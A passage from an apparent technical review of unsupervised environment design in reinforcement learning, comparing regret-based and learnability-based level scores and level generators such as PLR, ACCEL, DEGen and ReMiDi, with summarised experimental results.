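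MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that mastered levels often scored as highly as half-learned ones. On a solvable level with a pass/fail outcome, regret is roughly 1 − p, where p is the success rate, so a score that rises with success tends to favor low-regret levels, while the generator is meant to find high-regret ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspected that poor value estimates were the cause, since a robot that sees so little of the map can't predict well how an episode will end.

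These correlations were modest and came from one agent in one environment. The contents of the buffers are stronger evidence. Averaged over training and three runs, agents' success rates on the levels that PLR and ACCEL had stored were already between 84% and 97%, and the levels' mean learnability was 0.01 or 0.02 out of a possible 0.25. The agents were therefore spending most of their practice on levels they had nearly mastered.

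### Sampling for Learnability

The replacement that Rutherford and colleagues proposed, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), measures success rates directly:

1. Generate a large batch of random levels, 5,000 in JaxNav and 25,000 in MiniGrid, the standard grid mazes of this literature.
2. Run the current policy on every level, without training, and record its success rate.
3. Keep the levels with the highest p(1 − p), 100 in JaxNav and 1,000 in MiniGrid.
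4. Train on the selected levels for 50 to 100 updates, mixing in some random ones if desired, and then start again.

The levels that SFL selected had a mean success rate of 59% and a mean learnability of 0.22. In JaxNav, their wall counts and path lengths were similar to those of PLR's levels, but the robot had to steer around more corners.

The extra play in step 2 adds training time. The increase was small in single-robot JaxNav, a simulator that runs thousands of levels in parallel, where an SFL run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for PLR. With four robots, one SFL run took about 25 hours, compared with about 18 for an ACCEL run on the same kind of hardware. The method might be impractical on a slow simulator.

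Rutherford and colleagues compared SFL with domain randomisation and PLR in four environments, and with ACCEL in the three where ACCEL could edit levels. They used five or ten training runs per method. The size of SFL's advantage depended on the test. In single-robot JaxNav, the methods did about equally well on average over 10,000 random solvable levels, but SFL did better on the levels that each agent handled worst. The same happened in MiniGrid, where most methods also did about equally well on hand-designed mazes. In four-robot JaxNav, SFL was clearly ahead on both hand-designed and random maps. In XLand-MiniGrid, where each task has its own rules and goal, it beat PLR and domain randomisation. Extra tuning does not explain the advantage, because SFL had 60 tuning runs in JaxNav, while PLR had 90 and ACCEL had 270.

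SFL differs from PLR in more than its score, so the comparison alone does not establish that the score was at fault. Two further experiments by Rutherford and colleagues give stronger evidence. In the first, PLR and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC, and SFL got worse when it used PVL. In the second, they ran SFL's procedure with 1 − p as the score and sampled only solvable levels, which makes the score very close to true regret. This version matched SFL in single-robot JaxNav. It did poorly when they also allowed unsolvable levels, because those levels get the highest possible score. Regret is therefore a good target if the designer can measure it, but measuring it requires knowing which levels are solvable.

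The exact shape of p(1 − p) seems to matter less than the fact that it is zero at p = 0 and p = 1. A score that treated all levels with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 as equally good did worse than learnability, but still beat PLR and the other older methods in JaxNav and XLand-MiniGrid. Moving the peak from 0.5 to 0.6 slightly improved results in JaxNav, while a peak at 0.99 hurt performance. Much of SFL's gain may come from discarding levels that the agent always solves or always fails.

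### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have either tried to improve the regret estimate or adopted learnability. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *TRACED*, adding two terms to PVL. The first is the error of a separate network that learns to predict the agent's next observation. They argue that PVL covers only errors in the predicted value, while regret also depends on how accurately the agent models the environment. The second term, co-learnability, is the average fall in the difficulty scores of the levels replayed immediately after the agent trains on a given level. It favours levels where training also helps the agent on other levels. TRACED otherwise follows ACCEL, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the new score.

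Cho and colleagues also present a theorem that adding the prediction error tightens the estimate of regret. The theorem does not follow from their lemma, so the case for TRACED rests on its experiments. The lemma shows only that the missing part of regret is at most a constant times the prediction error, which means the missing part may be zero even when the error is large. If a wall flickers at random, for example, the next observation is hard to predict but the agent may have no regret, and adding the prediction error then makes the estimate worse. Cho and colleagues note that the term becomes noisy in highly random environments.

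They tested it on 12 MiniGrid mazes that the agents had not trained on, with ten training runs per method. "Robust PLR" in the table is the variant of PLR that updates the policy only on stored levels.

| Mean solve rate | 10,000 updates | 20,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| TRACED | 0.66 | not reported |
| ACCEL | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Robust PLR | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.23 | 0.41 |

TRACED learns faster than the others, but its lead over robust PLR given twice the training is 0.01, well below the standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. Cho and colleagues stopped TRACED at 10,000 updates because success rates oscillated in longer runs of both TRACED and ACCEL. In BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground and the maximum return is 300, TRACED averaged 90 over six terrains, compared with 50 for ACCEL after the same training and 63 after twice as much. The experiment used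 five runs.

It is unclear which of the two terms contributes more to TRACED's performance. In one set of MiniGrid runs, removing the prediction error lowered the solve rate from 0.70 to 0.40, while removing co-learnability lowered it only to 0.65. Another set nominally made the same removals by setting each term's weight to zero. The solve rate was 0.60 without the prediction error and 0.50 without co-learnability, so co-learnability appeared to matter more. Cho and colleagues also compared TRACED with SFL in four-robot JaxNav. The two performed similarly, but the test used three runs and about a fifth as much training as Rutherford and colleagues' original experiment.

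The tests of MNA are more informative because they keep the training method fixed and change only the score. The next table gives mean solve rates over eight runs on hand-designed levels. In Sokoban, the agent must push every box onto a storage square.

| | Plain mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| SFL | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| PLR with PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
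| PLR with MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PLR with MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |

The choice of score makes a moderate difference in plain mazes, but it can determine whether training works at all in mazes with a key. Only a few random mazes need the key, and PLR with either of the older scores did worse than training on random levels. MNA raised PLR's solve rate from 0.29 to 0.84. SFL's solve rate fell between these, and the paper that introduced MNA suggests that a success rate, which records only how an episode ended, may be too coarse when one added feature makes a level much harder. The same paper pairs MNA with a generator that builds each level as the agent explores it. When the generator was trained to maximise PVL or MaxMC instead, it produced agents no better than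 those trained with domain randomisation.

The ranking reverses in Sokoban, where MaxMC does much better than MNA under ACCEL. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, and many of the rest are hard. The paper tentatively suggests that MaxMC works better when a large share of the levels with non-zero scores are already difficult, so there is less need to search for hard ones. No score in the table is best in every environment, and a designer with a new environment has little basis for choosing a score without trying several.

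Learnability has also been used in settings very different from mazes. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) used it to select levels for Craftax, a game of gathering resources and fighting, with a language model writing the code for new levels. Their agents' mean return was 17% higher than that of the strongest alternative, but this result reflects the whole system and doesn't isolate the effect of the learnability score. Agents often ignored a level's goal and collected easy rewards instead, so a low success rate could mean that the level was too hard or that the agent had not pursued the goal. Mitsides and colleagues had to add a large bonus for reaching the goal to make the success rates usable.

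### Does learnability give up the guarantee?

The theorem behind PAIRED applies to a generator that maximises regret. If the generator maximises learnability instead, the game is no longer zero-sum and the proof fails. The agent could then stop improving without fixing its worst weakness. Suppose it fails every maze with a locked door, although all of them are solvable. Its regret on these mazes is maximal, so a regret-maximising generator would offer them until the agent improved. Their learnability is 0, so SFL would not select them. Mixing in random levels helps only if such mazes are common among them.

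Learnability can also be low on levels the agent has solved but where it still has regret. The agent in the earlier example, which solves an easy maze slowly, has a regret of about 0.41, but its learnability is 0 if it always reaches the goal.

The older scores never provided the guarantee either, because the theorem is about true regret. Suppose a score is always within η of the true regret, and the generator always picks the level with the highest score. The regret on that level is within 2η of the true maximum, because the score may be η too high on the chosen level and η too low on the level with the highest true regret. If the agent can't improve against this generator, its worst-case regret is within 2η of the minimum possible. In the MaxMC example the error was 0.6, so the margin is at least 1.2. Regret can't exceed 1 when returns run from 0 to 1, so a guarantee with that margin rules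 nothing out.

The older scores, PVL, MaxMC and MNA, would also have missed the mazes with locked doors. An agent that always fails a level gets no positive surprises from it (PVL), has no high return recorded on it (MaxMC), and triggers MNA's rule for unsolved levels. All three scores are therefore zero or below on those mazes, as is learnability.

The reply is convincing for anyone choosing between PVL, MaxMC and learnability. It is a weaker reason to abandon regret altogether, because SFL worked as well with near-perfect regret as with learnability. Reducing the error in a regret estimate also reduces the 2η margin, whereas p(1 − p) would still be 0 on a solvable level that the agent always fails, even if it were measured perfectly. Learnability also requires a clear definition of success, and Rutherford and colleagues limit SFL to deterministic environments with pass/fail outcomes. They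 suggest the variance of returns as a possible substitute in other environments, but did not test it.

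## Producing the levels: learned generators, replay and mutation

A score can only rank levels that already exist. In mazes with a key and a locked door, for example, few random layouts require the key, so a method that scores random mazes may rarely find one that does, even if its score is accurate. Environment design methods also differ in how they produce levels. PAIRED trains a network to build them. Other methods draw levels at random and store the best ones, or make small changes to levels that have scored well. Of two methods from 2026, one builds the maze around the agent as it explores, and the other has a language model write each level as a program.

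### Training a network to build levels

PAIRED's generator also learns by reinforcement learning, and each maze it designs is one episode. At each step, the generator observes the unfinished maze and adds something to it. It receives a reward only after the maze is complete and both students have played it. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines why this approach works less well in practice than the equilibrium theorem suggests.

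The generator is difficult to train partly because it receives only one reward for dozens of decisions. Suppose a maze with 25 blocks produces a gap of 0.4 between the two students. One block may have created the dead end that trapped the protagonist while the other 24 made no difference, but the reward is the same for all of them. The number of possible designs makes this worse, because the generator has to set more than 169 parameters in a maze before it gets any feedback. The reward for a given maze also changes as the students learn. The gap of 0.4 may fall to 0 after the protagonist's next few updates, so the generator has to keep relearning what to build.

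In the maze experiments, the generator's choices narrowed to a small range of designs before training finished. Researchers call this entropy collapse, because entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. The mazes became emptier as training went on, and the students learned little from them.

PAIRED failed in another way on car racing, where the generator places up to 12 control points that define a closed track. Early in training, the generator found tracks that the antagonist drove well and the protagonist drove badly, and the protagonist never caught up. After 2 million steps the tracks became much simpler. After 5 million, the protagonist still couldn't drive plain round tracks, although the antagonist had learned to do so with the same algorithm and training tracks. PAIRED produces a curriculum only if the protagonist closes each performance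 gap with the antagonist. Because it didn't do so here, the generator kept earning reward for easy tracks.

Mediratta and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first is an entropy bonus, which rewards the generator and both students for keeping their choices varied. The second is imitation, which adds a term to the protagonist's training that pulls its action probabilities towards the antagonist's. A two-way version also pulls the antagonist's towards the protagonist's. They trained agents on sparse mazes with at most 25 blocks and tested them on 12 harder mazes, with five runs per method.

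| Method | Mean solve rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.24 |
| PAIRED with one-way imitation | 0.18 |
| PAIRED with two-way imitation | 0.18 |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 0.45 |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus and two-way imitation | 0.39 |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus and one-way imitation | 0.59 |
| Robust PLR | 0.64 |

The entropy bonus, which PAIRED's default settings had set to zero, nearly doubled the solve rate. Some of PAIRED's poor reputation therefore comes from tuning rather than from the idea of a learned generator. Imitation by itself made the agents worse, perhaps because copying another student helps little when both see the same few designs.

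The best combination also varied between environments. In car racing, the entropy bonus with two-way imitation worked best, and it clearly beat robust PLR on a set of Formula One tracks. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, the bonus alone worked best. A designer with a new environment would therefore have to search for the right combination again.

A learned generator can in principle produce levels that random sampling almost never would, and can apply what it has learned about one maze to the next. The entropy bonus limits this advantage, because it pushes the generator back towards random placement.

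### Replaying the best random levels

Prioritised level replay (PLR) has no generator to train. It works as follows:

1. With a fixed probability r, choose a level from a buffer of stored levels. Otherwise, draw a new one at random.
2. Let the agent play the level and update its policy.
3. Score the level, and store it if it scores higher than the worst level in the buffer.

The choice in step 1 depends on each level's score and on how long ago the agent last played it. Mitsides and colleagues give the probability of replaying level i as

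P(i) = (1 − τ) × (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β) + τ × (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

The highest-scoring level has rank 1. The temperature β controls how strongly the method favours top-ranked levels, c counts the levels sampled so far, Cᵢ is the value of c when the agent last trained on level i, and τ is the weight given to age. Age matters because a level's stored score reflects the agent as it was when it last trained on that level. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* uses 8,000 stored levels, β = 1 and τ = 0.3. With these settings, the top level gets about 7% of all replays from its score alone, compared with 0.0125% if all levels were equally likely.

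*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proposed robust PLR, which changes only step 2. The agent still plays the new random levels so the algorithm can score them, but it updates its policy only on replayed levels, so it learns from fewer of the episodes it plays.

The earlier example with open rooms, mazes and sealed rooms shows why this can help. On random layouts, policy A averages 0.73 and policy B 0.46, a lead of 0.27 for A. In mazes, B leads by 0.5. Suppose the agent replays stored levels 30% of the time and every replayed level is a maze, the kind on which A has the most regret. B then has an advantage of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 from the replayed levels, which is smaller than A's advantage of 0.7 × 0.27 = 0.189 from the random ones. The agent therefore settles on A, whose largest regret is 0.5, although a mixture of the two policies could reduce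 that to 2/9. Choosing different levels to replay wouldn't fix this, because the replayed levels are already the worst ones for A.

If the agent updates only on replayed levels, the game is the same as in PAIRED's theorem, and at equilibrium the agent plays the minimax regret mixture. Updating on the random levels as well does not always cause harm. With half of the levels replayed, B's possible gain of 0.25 outweighs A's 0.135, so the buffer can still push the agent to the right mixture.

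Jiang and colleagues proved a general bound. If returns lie between U_min and U_max, the worst-case regret of ordinary PLR's equilibrium policy is within

2(U_max − U_min)(1 − r)

of the minimum possible, provided the buffer selects levels by true regret. With returns from 0 to 1 and r = 0.5, this margin is 1, which is as large as regret can get, so the bound says nothing. When the agent learns only from replayed levels, r is in effect 1 and the margin disappears. The proof assumes that the replayed levels have the highest regret in the entire design space. A real buffer contains only levels that random sampling has found, ranked by an estimate such as positive value loss. Jiang and colleagues also emphasise that the theorem doesn't say whether training will reach equilibrium.

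The experiments used ten runs per method. In mazes, robust PLR solved significantly more test levels than either ordinary PLR or domain randomisation after the same number of policy updates, though it also had to play extra episodes to score levels. Well before 250 million training steps, both versions of PLR had surpassed the results PAIRED achieved after 3 billion. The agents trained with robust PLR had learned an approximate right-hand rule, which keeps a wall on the right while moving.

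Car racing provides a better test of the advice to train on less data. Robust PLR had the same amount of driving experience as ordinary PLR and made half as many updates, but it performed significantly better on 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits, none of which the generator's 12 control points could reproduce. This supports the advice but doesn't confirm the theory behind it, because high-scoring tracks may just be better practice, whether or not the agent was near an equilibrium.

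Jiang and colleagues also combined the two approaches in REPAIRED, which gives each of PAIRED's students a buffer of levels built by the PAIRED generator. REPAIRED beat PAIRED in both environments but did worse than domain randomisation in car racing, where replay did not fully make up for the generator's poor levels.

PLR's variety and bias come entirely from the random generator, because the buffer changes how often the agent sees a level but never creates one. Jiang and colleagues suggest that random search works well in these mazes because regret depends on only a few features of the layout, and they warn that it may fail in larger design spaces. For example, suppose that each cell has a 50% chance of being a wall, and that a locked door matters only if it fills the one gap in a wall straight across the maze. In a row of 13 cells, the chance that the 12 cells other than the door are all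 walls is 1 in 4,096. In a row of 21, the chance that the other 20 are all walls is about 1 in a million.

### Changing levels that already work

Small changes to good levels can reach places that random sampling seldom does. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, used this kind of evolutionary search before the term "unsupervised environment design" existed. Their agents were simulated two-legged walkers on two-dimensional obstacle courses. POET keeps a collection of terrains, each paired with its own walker, and repeats four steps:

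1. Train each walker on its own terrain.
2. Copy some of the terrains and change the type or difficulty of their obstacles.
3. Discard any copy that is too easy or too hard for the current walkers, as judged by the rewards they earn on it.
4. Try walkers on one another's terrains, and replace a terrain's walker if one from elsewhere does better.

The last step can help when a walker has settled into a poor gait. More practice on the same terrain may only refine that gait, but a walker brought in from another terrain may have a better one.

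Wang and colleagues found that POET solved many terrains that training directly on the same terrain could not. A control method that built a curriculum leading straight to the target terrain, without branching into others, also failed on many of them. The harder terrains therefore seem to need skills that a walker is more likely to acquire on terrains outside the direct route to the target. However, the comparison favours POET because it used terrains that POET had produced and solved. It doesn't measure how many terrains direct training could solve and POET could not.

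POET does not use regret. It makes terrains harder for the walkers without comparing their results with the best possible result, so Jiang and colleagues describe it as a population of minimax adversaries. The filter in step 3 keeps out hopeless terrains, but somebody who knows the environment has to set its reward limits. POET also produces specialists, so a user would have to decide which walker to send onto a new terrain. POET's success on its own terrains is therefore not evidence that any one walker is robust.

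ACCEL, short for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels, combines this kind of mutation with robust PLR and trains a single agent. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) sets out the algorithm:

1. Fill part of the buffer with random levels.
2. At each round, either draw a new random level or replay a stored one. Score new levels without updating the policy, and train on replayed ones.
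3. After a replay, make a few random edits to some of the replayed levels.
4. Let the agent play the edited levels without updating its policy, and store those with high scores.

ACCEL trains only one agent, so it runs on a single desktop graphics card. The paper carries over robust PLR's guarantee that the agent has a minimax regret policy if training reaches equilibrium.

According to Jiang, the main assumption is that a small edit changes regret only slightly. If a single edit changes regret by at most 0.05, every level within four edits of a level with a regret of 0.6 has a regret of at least 0.4. Finding one high-regret level then leads to a group of useful levels. Jiang also describes a "hard" rule that chooses which levels to edit by ranking them on estimated regret minus return. This favours levels where the agent has high regret and which it struggles to solve.

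Mazes with a locked door break the assumption, because filling in the last gap beside the door makes the key necessary, and that single edit can raise regret from almost nothing to its maximum. Scores on nearby mazes don't predict this jump, so the search has to make the edit by luck. Once it has found such a maze, it can change walls elsewhere without making the key unnecessary. This may explain why, when both used MaxMC, ACCEL did much better than PLR in the key mazes described earlier but only slightly better in plain ones.

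The variety of ACCEL's levels depends on its starting levels and the edits it can make. An edited level resembles its parent, and a chain of edits continues only if each level scores well enough to stay in the buffer. The Sokoban experiments in "Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation" show how much the choice of edits matters. One edit added or removed a box together with its storage square, so the puzzles could become harder one box at a time. Adding a box without a square would have made them impossible. Suitable edits did not make up for an unsuitable score, however. With MaxMC, ACCEL solved more test puzzles than any other method, but with MNA it solved fewer than PLR.

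Mediratta and colleagues also replaced PAIRED's generator with ACCEL's random editor but kept the gap between the two students as the measure of regret. In BipedalWalker, this version did better than PAIRED but worse than ACCEL. In mazes, it did worse than ACCEL and worse than PAIRED with an entropy bonus. The editing was the same as ACCEL's, so the two-student gap probably selected worse levels than ACCEL's score, positive value loss.

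### Building the maze as the agent explores

"Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation" returns to the learned generator and deals with its late reward. Its method, DEGen, uses the fact that the agent sees only a 5×5 patch of the maze at a time:

1. Start with an empty level and place the agent at a random position.
2. Have the generator fill every cell that the agent can see and that has no contents yet, choosing between a wall, an empty space, the goal, the key and the door.
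3. Let the agent take one step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the episode ends, then update both networks.

The scores from the previous section are averages over the time steps of an episode, so they can be divided among the generator's decisions. The reward for each decision is the part of the score that accumulates before the next decision. If the generator places a dead end and the agent walks into it, the generator receives the reward soon after placing it. The generator also never has to set cells that the agent will not see, and setting them would only add noise.

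To isolate the effect of building the maze gradually, the paper compares DEGen with a generator that completes each maze before play begins. Both use MNA as the score. Agents trained with the generator that builds in advance solved 34% of plain test mazes and 8% of mazes with a key, well below domain randomisation. Agents trained with DEGen solved 96% and 93%. Part of the gain comes from variety, because the agent's moves are partly random, so even a generator with a fixed policy receives different inputs and produces different mazes.

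The advantage over replay and mutation depends on maze size. The next table shows mean solve rates on hand-designed mazes that require the key. All the methods in it used MNA, with eight runs each.

| Size of training mazes | 13×13 | 17×17 | 21×21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| ACCEL | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| DEGen | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

DEGen and PLR perform equally well at 17×17. At 21×21, DEGen solves almost twice as many mazes, which fits Jiang and colleagues' warning about random search in large design spaces. Agents at the two larger sizes had half as many updates as those at the smallest, so the fall from left to right is not due to size alone. Within each column, every method had the same number of updates but not the same computing time. At the smallest size, a DEGen run took about 26 hours, compared with 7 for PLR and 6 for ACCEL. Nobody has tested whether PLR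 would catch up in large mazes with as much time.

DEGen is also biased, because its training pulls the generator towards a fixed mixture that the designer chose: 48.5% walls, 48.5% empty cells, and 1% each for the goal, key and door. The rules allow at most one goal, one key and one door in each maze, but nothing prevents the generator from enclosing the agent in walls. Training doesn't reward it for doing so, because MNA is zero on any level that the agent has not solved. The paper reports that random starting positions increased variety and improved the agents.

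Generating the maze as the agent explores it also makes regret harder to define. The best achievable return is defined for a complete level, but DEGen never generates some parts of the maze. It could also respond to a left turn by putting the goal on the right. MNA avoids this problem because it uses only the path the agent took, but the robustness theorem does not straightforwardly extend to such a generator.

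In Sokoban, DEGen solved 49% of the puzzles, about the same as ACCEL's best result, and four of the 20 puzzles went unsolved by every method. DEGen also requires a rule that links each part of the level to what the agent can see. That is simple on a grid but, according to the paper, is likely to be much harder in three-dimensional games and robotics.

### Levels written by a language model

Editing tiles can't introduce a weaker monster or give the agent better equipment at the start. In Dreaming in Code, Mitsides and colleagues represent each level as a Python program that can do both. The program sets the starting conditions, some of the game's rules, such as how much damage monsters do, and a goal. It generates a new layout for each episode. The game is Craftax, in which an agent must gather materials and make tools before it can survive on the deeper floors. New levels come from the following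 cycle:

1. Choose a parent level that the agent solves at least half the time and that has no offspring solved in 25% of attempts or more. Among these, prefer levels with high learnability.
2. Give a language model the game's rules, a description of the parent, and the agent's success rates on the parent and in the full game. Ask it to describe a new level.
3. Ask the model to turn the description into a program.
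4. Run the program briefly, and discard it if it fails.
5. Train the agent on a mixture of new levels, stored levels and the full game, which always takes up 20% of the training.

The rule in step 1 directs the search towards skills that the agent has but that have not yet led to anything harder. In one example, the agent's goal in the parent level was to make iron armour, and the level provided workstations and nearby materials. Because the agent was succeeding, the language model removed this help and extended the goal.

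Mitsides and colleagues trained agents for 2 billion steps and tested them on 1,024 unseen Craftax worlds, with eight runs. Agents trained with Dreaming in Code achieved a mean return of 48.55. The best alternative was ordinary training with no curriculum, at 41.59, so PLR, Sampling for Learnability and domain randomisation gave no improvement over ordinary training. Those methods selected from random seeds, which change the terrain but not the long sequence of skills the game requires. Agents trained with Dreaming in Code also made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best alternative, and defeated a gnome warrior in 15%, compared with 0%.

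They also removed parts of the system, using five runs for each variant.

| Version | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Parent chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smallest language model tried | 44.38 |
| Language model chooses only the goal | 42.82 |
| No information about the agent or the parent | 41.12 |

The last row helps interpret the comparison with other methods, because only the language model had been told the rules of the game. Without information about the agent, the system did no better than ordinary training, so knowing the rules was not enough. Most of the gain also disappeared when the model could choose goals but not change the world. Choosing parents at random lowered return by only about two points, but it cut the success rate against gnome warriors from 14.7% to 0.6%. The choice of parent therefore matters most for the skills that take longest to reach.

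The check in step 4 tests only whether a program runs, and about 60% of programs pass. A level that asks for a diamond in a world without diamonds could pass too. Such a level is excluded as a parent only after the agent has practised on it, when its success rate of 0 gives it a learnability of 0. The same happens to a solvable level that is still too difficult. The opposite error is also possible, because a level that the agent wins half the time by chance keeps a high learnability forever.

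The search starts from four handwritten levels, which cover collecting coal, fighting a zombie, making a pickaxe and meeting basic needs. The language model is instructed to make one main change at a time. This resembles ACCEL's small edits, except that what counts as small depends on the model's understanding of the game. The programs can only adjust what the game engine allows, so they can't add new mechanics, and each new game needs its own programming interface. A run took about 32 hours, nearly half of it spent compiling the new programs, compared with 9 hours for ordinary training. The language model ran on four additional graphics cards.

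The test worlds came from the same game that made up a fifth of the agent's training. The results are therefore good evidence that written levels help an agent learn difficult skills in a game it has trained on, but they don't measure how well it would cope if the rules changed.

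## When pursuing the highest regret misleads training

Most of the methods so far look for the levels with the highest regret or estimated regret. This works only if the agent can still learn to reduce that regret. It may be unable to when it can't see a feature of the level that determines the right action. The agent may then keep practising a guess that more practice can't improve, or learn to guess with probabilities that are wrong for the conditions it will meet in deployment.

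### Regret that no policy can remove

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a T-shaped maze. The goal is at the left or right end of the crossbar, but the agent can't see which. Reaching it earns +1 and going the wrong way earns −1. If the agent goes left with probability p, its expected return is 2p − 1 when the goal is on the left. The best possible return is 1, so its regret is 2(1 − p). When the goal is on the right, its regret is 2p. The worst-case regret is lowest at p = 1/2, where both regrets are 1. This regret is irreducible, because no policy with the same view of the maze can get its regret below 1 for both goal positions.

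Now add ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns at most 0.9 and failing earns 0.

| | Regret on T-mazes | Largest regret on ordinary mazes | Largest regret overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at the T, solves every ordinary maze | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guesses at the T, solves no ordinary maze | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Both policies are minimax regret policies, and the criterion doesn't favour the useful one. A generator that maximises regret also never produces the ordinary mazes, so the agent may never learn to solve them. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. It doesn't contradict the theorem that a minimax regret policy solves every solvable level, because that theorem assumes a single policy can solve them all.

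The damage depends on the size of the rewards. If the T-mazes gave rewards of +0.4 and −0.4, guessing would leave a regret of 0.4. The generator would then produce ordinary mazes until the agent's regret on them fell to 0.4, and training could stop there.

Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some, one policy can do well on every level, and imperfect regret estimates also make the problem less severe. However, not every estimate helps. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the predicted return from the highest return so far, so after a single lucky guess in a T-maze, it gives the level a score of 1 if the prediction is accurately 0. If the agent guesses each side equally often, learnability gives the level 0.25, the highest possible learnability score.

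### Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret

Beukman and colleagues break the tie by playing the game again on the levels that the generator left out. Their refinement, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, relies on the agent's history, which is the sequence of its observations and actions so far in an episode. The procedure is as follows:

1. Solve the ordinary minimax regret game. The solution consists of a policy and a mixture of levels that the generator offers.
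2. Fix the policy's behaviour on every history that can occur when it plays those levels.
3. Remove those levels from the generator's options and solve the game again, letting the agent change its behaviour only on other histories.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the generator has offered every level in the design space.

In the example, the first round fixes the agent's policy at the T as an even guess. The generator can then produce only ordinary mazes, so the agent has to learn to solve them.

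The new policy still minimises the maximum regret. Its returns on the removed levels can't change, because its behaviour there is fixed. On the remaining levels, the agent could always keep its old policy, so the new equilibrium can't have a higher worst-case regret than before. Beukman and colleagues also prove that the final policy acts like a player who holds some belief about which level it is on, updates that belief by Bayes' rule and chooses the best action given that belief.

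Applying minimax regret afresh at every point in an episode can ruin a good policy. Suppose the agent is on level A or level B, receives a signal that is right 99% of the time, and must bet $100 on which level it is. Following the signal gains $98 on average on either level, a regret of $2. After the signal arrives, both levels are still possible, and minimax regret does not depend on how likely each one is. Reapplying it then makes the agent bet on each level half the time, which gains nothing on average and has a regret of $100. The refinement avoids this by never changing behaviour on histories that earlier rounds have fixed.

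This also limits how much the refinement can improve the policy. If an ordinary maze starts with the same view as a T-maze, the agent has to guess its first move there too. The resulting policy is the best available under that restriction, but it may be worse than the best policy for the ordinary mazes alone.

### How ReMiDi works

ReMiDi, short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions, is an algorithm for finding such a policy. Beukman and colleagues built their version on robust PLR:

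1. Run robust PLR for a fixed period to fill a buffer with high-regret levels.
2. Start a new buffer. Let the agent play each new random level, repeat its actions on the levels in the earlier buffers, and compare the observations.
3. Reject the new level if the whole episode matches one on an earlier level. Otherwise, store it if its regret is high enough.
4. Train on the new buffer, but update the policy only on the parts of episodes that differ from those on earlier levels.
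5. After another fixed period, start the next buffer. The maze experiments used four.

The algorithm uses a fixed period instead of waiting for equilibrium, which is hard to detect. It also trains a single network, so an update on ordinary mazes can change what the agent does in a T-maze. The agent's behaviour on earlier levels is therefore only approximately fixed.

The simplest test used three pairs of one-step levels. The two levels in each pair looked the same to the agent but required opposite actions. Given the rewards, the lowest worst-case regret the agent could achieve was 1 on one pair and 0.175 on each of the other two. Under ordinary minimax regret training, the generator soon offered only the pair with a regret of 1, and the agent did not reach the lowest possible regret on the other two. With ReMiDi, the agent reached it on all three.

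In the maze experiment, half of all random levels were T-mazes. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on these and did poorly on hand-designed ordinary mazes. ReMiDi stopped storing T-mazes after its first buffer and solved more of the test mazes. In another version, the agent could see nothing in half of the random levels. Robust PLR again trained mostly on these levels, but its agents solved many ordinary mazes, though ReMiDi's agents did better. Practice on levels with irreducible regret can therefore teach something useful.

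A lever game shows the tie most clearly. The agent chooses one of 64 levers, only one of which is correct. On some levels the agent can see the answer, and it receives +1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. On other levels the answer is hidden, and the rewards are +10 and −10. Random guessing with a hidden answer leaves a regret of about 19.7, while regret with a visible answer can never exceed 2. When the answer was hidden, agents trained with ReMiDi and robust PLR both chose correctly about once in 64 attempts, the best possible rate. When it was visible, ReMiDi's agents were always right, while robust PLR's were effectively guessing.

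The last experiment used simulated robots. Some levels required the robot to walk while the generator distorted its movements. Others ended after one action, with a reward of +10,000 or −10,000 depending on information the robot did not have. The table gives mean returns over ten runs for walking without distortion.

| | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
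| Minimax training | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

These are large differences, but Beukman and colleagues designed the environments to have high irreducible regret, and a guess worth plus or minus 10,000 is an extreme case. The results show that stagnation can happen and that ReMiDi can prevent it, but not how often it happens in practice. The comparison also leaves out domain randomisation, which would have trained on ordinary levels about half the time in these experiments.

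### What the refinement costs

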